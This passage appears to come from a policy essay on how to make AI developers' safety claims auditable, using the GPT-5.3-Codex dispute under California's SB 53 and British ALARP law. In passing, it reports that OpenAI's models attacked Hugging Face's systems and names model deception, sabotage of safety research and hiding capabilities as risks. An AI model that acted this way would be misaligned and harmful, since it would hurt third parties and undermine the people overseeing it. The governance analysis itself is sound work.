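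A claim that a committee judged the safeguards adequate is the hardest to refute, because it is about what the committee concluded. If the model helps someone cause a disaster a month later, the committee was probably wrong, but the claim remains true. An auditor can still find out whether the committee saw the red team's worst results or only a summary.

### The same release under each claim

Suppose a developer has a policy for models that are good at hacking. Before release, outsiders must spend at least two weeks trying to get past the safeguards, and engineers must fix any workarounds the outsiders find. A safety committee must then conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Twelve outsiders spend 15 days testing and find three workarounds. The engineers fix all three, the outsiders confirm the repairs, and the committee votes six to one for release. The company announces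 that it has complied with its policy.

An auditor who saw the records could confirm that staff took every step and that the committee judged the safeguards adequate. But nobody could check the residual risk against the company's limit, because the company hasn't set one. If an outside researcher estimated that the model would cause between 0.2 and 5 extra deaths a year, the company could call that acceptable and critics could disagree, and both positions would be consistent with the policy.

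Even if the company had a limit of two deaths a year, the auditor couldn't tell whether the release complied unless the policy specified which part of the range to compare with the limit. If it specified the top of the range, the release would fail.

### How much a pass tells outsiders

Suppose an outsider believes that half of all new models are safe enough to release. A fair test against a fixed criterion passes 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. When the outsider hears that a model passed, the chance that it is safe rises to:

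(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

The same calculation gives very different answers if the developer interferes with the criterion or the estimates:

| What the developer does | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criterion before testing and applies it honestly | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Sets it before testing but loosens it after half of all failures | 95% | 60% | 61% |
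| Writes it after testing so that every model passes | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Sets it before testing but lowers its risk estimates to reverse three-quarters of all failures | 97.5% | 80% | 55% |

If a company passes every model, outsiders learn nothing from its announcement that a model passed. A company that decides what risk is acceptable after seeing the results may still reject some models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without having a numerical limit, and outsiders who know that a company sometimes does this can give more weight to its approvals. But they have to judge the company's character, whereas they can read a criterion dated before the assessment for themselves.

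The last row shows the opposite danger. A strict criterion gives a developer more reason to lower its risk estimates, and a pass can then be weaker evidence of acceptable risk than a pass from a developer that openly rewrites its rules half the time.

Vague wording is an even easier way to avoid failing. If a law punishes companies for breaking their own policies, a company that promises 600 tests of its filters and runs 550 has broken the law. A competitor that promises "appropriate testing" and runs 50 probably hasn't. California's SB 53 creates an incentive to be vague because it requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, as telling Fortune that "It's totally up to them to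 choose what the rules are." A regulator could reduce the incentive by requiring every company to run a minimum number of tests, since no company would then gain by leaving the number out.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which covered finding vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's threshold on all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it said only that it couldn't rule High out. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam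 Altman, had written less cautiously that the model "hits 'high'".

The High rating called for extra safeguards, and the dispute was about which ones. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke both its own framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. The safeguards OpenAI announced included monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and enforcement based on threat intelligence. The system card describes them as designed to disrupt "threat actors", meaning people who would misuse the model.

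OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

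Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

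OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. But outsiders first read about the autonomy condition in a document that OpenAI published with the model that benefited from it. They therefore can't tell whether OpenAI intended the condition all along or added it once it knew the test results.

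OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It couldn't tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model did. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from proxy tests and expert opinion that the model lacked that capability. In the governance framework it published that May, OpenAI promised to treat one-time tests of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do. If OpenAI had applied that principle to autonomy in February, the release would have been harder to justify without the extra safeguards.

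Because OpenAI had never stated a limit on risk, the two sides could argue only about whether the company had followed its policy.

### What happened next

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed by early December 2026.

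OpenAI's governance framework is now its designated framework under California law. It has three tiers of cyber capability, and the middle one closely resembles the old definition of High. For that tier, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and lists no safeguards against misalignment. The Preparedness Framework remained in use alongside it, but the new document gives critics less basis for repeating February's complaint.

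Outsiders can still compare a model with published definitions themselves. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability. Johnston based this on "a plain reading".

In September, the Midas Project made another allegation, which is easier to check. Forlini reports that under the governance framework, OpenAI was supposed to give each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI had instead rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

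Anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier, but nobody outside OpenAI can test a model's autonomy the way OpenAI does. Still, the missing tiers show only that OpenAI didn't publish them there. It may have assigned them privately, and an auditor would need internal records to find out. OpenAI also has some room to argue that it complied, because under the framework the company will use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details" of its assessments, and no tiers are defined for manipulation.

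The state sued OpenAI on other grounds on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The state had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

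An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). As of the day after the state filed suit, no court had ruled on any of the allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

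California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Its nuisance claim argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If a court accepts that argument, it could rule against OpenAI even if staff fully followed the company's policy. The court would then be deciding, after the harm had happened, how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI could fairly object that nobody had told it the standard beforehand. But the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company can hardly claim to need a numerical limit to know that its agents shouldn't break into another company's computers.

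The lawsuit also suggests how little an outside auditor might see. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An auditor without legal powers would depend even more on what a company chose to hand over.

### How British regulators and courts judge an ALARP claim

A British company that says its risk is as low as reasonably practicable is also judging its own safeguards adequate, but others can overrule that judgment. If the company is prosecuted as an employer under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, it must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only prove that the employer exposed its workers to a material risk. They don't have to identify exactly what it should have done differently.

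Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace safety regulator, usually begin with established good practice, such as the precautions in recognised codes and standards. A company may use other measures if it can show that they work at least as well, but it can't use a cost-benefit calculation to justify simply leaving out an established precaution. A company therefore knows much of what inspectors will expect before it designs its safeguards, even without a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

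The courts consider what an employer knew, or should have known, at the time. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned knitwear workers with hearing loss from noise below 90 decibels, the limit in an official code from 1972. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two larger companies that had understood the danger sooner lost that protection several years earlier. A published limit can protect a company that complies with it, but only until the company has good reason to think the limit is too loose.

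Employers sometimes win, as in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), where a rare geological fault brought down part of a mine roof and killed a miner. The House of Lords accepted that propping the roof throughout the mine wasn't reasonably practicable, partly because the props would have given only limited protection against such a fall.

If OpenAI had been subject to this kind of duty in February 2026, the argument would have been less about what its framework meant. Once a prosecutor had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed people to a material risk from misaligned behaviour, OpenAI would have had to prove that further safeguards would cost grossly more than they were worth. With the burden of proof on OpenAI, its lack of a definitive test for autonomy would have counted against it.

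But British inspectors can draw on decades of codes and accidents, while an AI inspector would have far less established practice to compare a developer with. A court may also rule years after the event, too late to stop a release. A finding that risk is ALARP doesn't include a figure for how much risk remains, so it can't show that the risk is below a stated level.

### Records that make a claim checkable

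The most basic record is a copy of the criterion with a date that the developer can't alter. The developer can publish the copy or deposit it with a regulator. If the criterion contains dangerous details, such as which steps in making a weapon the tests cover, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the document. Anyone who later sees the document can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of five documents with different limits and reveal only the most convenient document, so developers should have to register one criterion for each model, much as researchers register a trial's main outcome.

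Developers should log each change to the criterion, with the reason. SB 53 allows 30 days for publishing changes to a framework, and OpenAI gives itself the same period. It could therefore loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the explanation at the end of the month. If a change makes a release easier, the developer should publish the log entry before the release.

The log should also include interpretations, because a new interpretation can matter as much as a new rule when a company is deciding whether it needs a safeguard. OpenAI described the autonomy condition as a clarification of its policy, so a log limited to amendments could leave it out.

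Developers also need to record how uncertain their results are and what they will do if a result is close to the threshold. On the benchmark OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time. Its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough to count as High, succeeded 87% of the time. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI treats a model as High when it can't rule out that the model is High, which is a sensible way to handle a difference this small. Developers should write down such a rule for every ability that affects which safeguards they need.

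Finally, somebody independent should read the criterion before seeing any results. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' input on risk assessments and safeguards. A reviewer could receive the criterion in March and get written answers to questions about any unclear wording. When the results arrive in May, the reviewer would compare them with the criterion and report that the model passed, that it failed, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The reviewer needs to be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise a developer with poor evidence could present the absence of a failure as a pass.

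A reviewer who read OpenAI's framework in January 2026 could have asked whether High cyber capability alone required safeguards against misalignment, and how the company would decide whether a model had long-range autonomy. Written answers would have settled most of the argument about wording before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. The reviewer would still have had to judge from the results whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to show that the model lacked autonomy.
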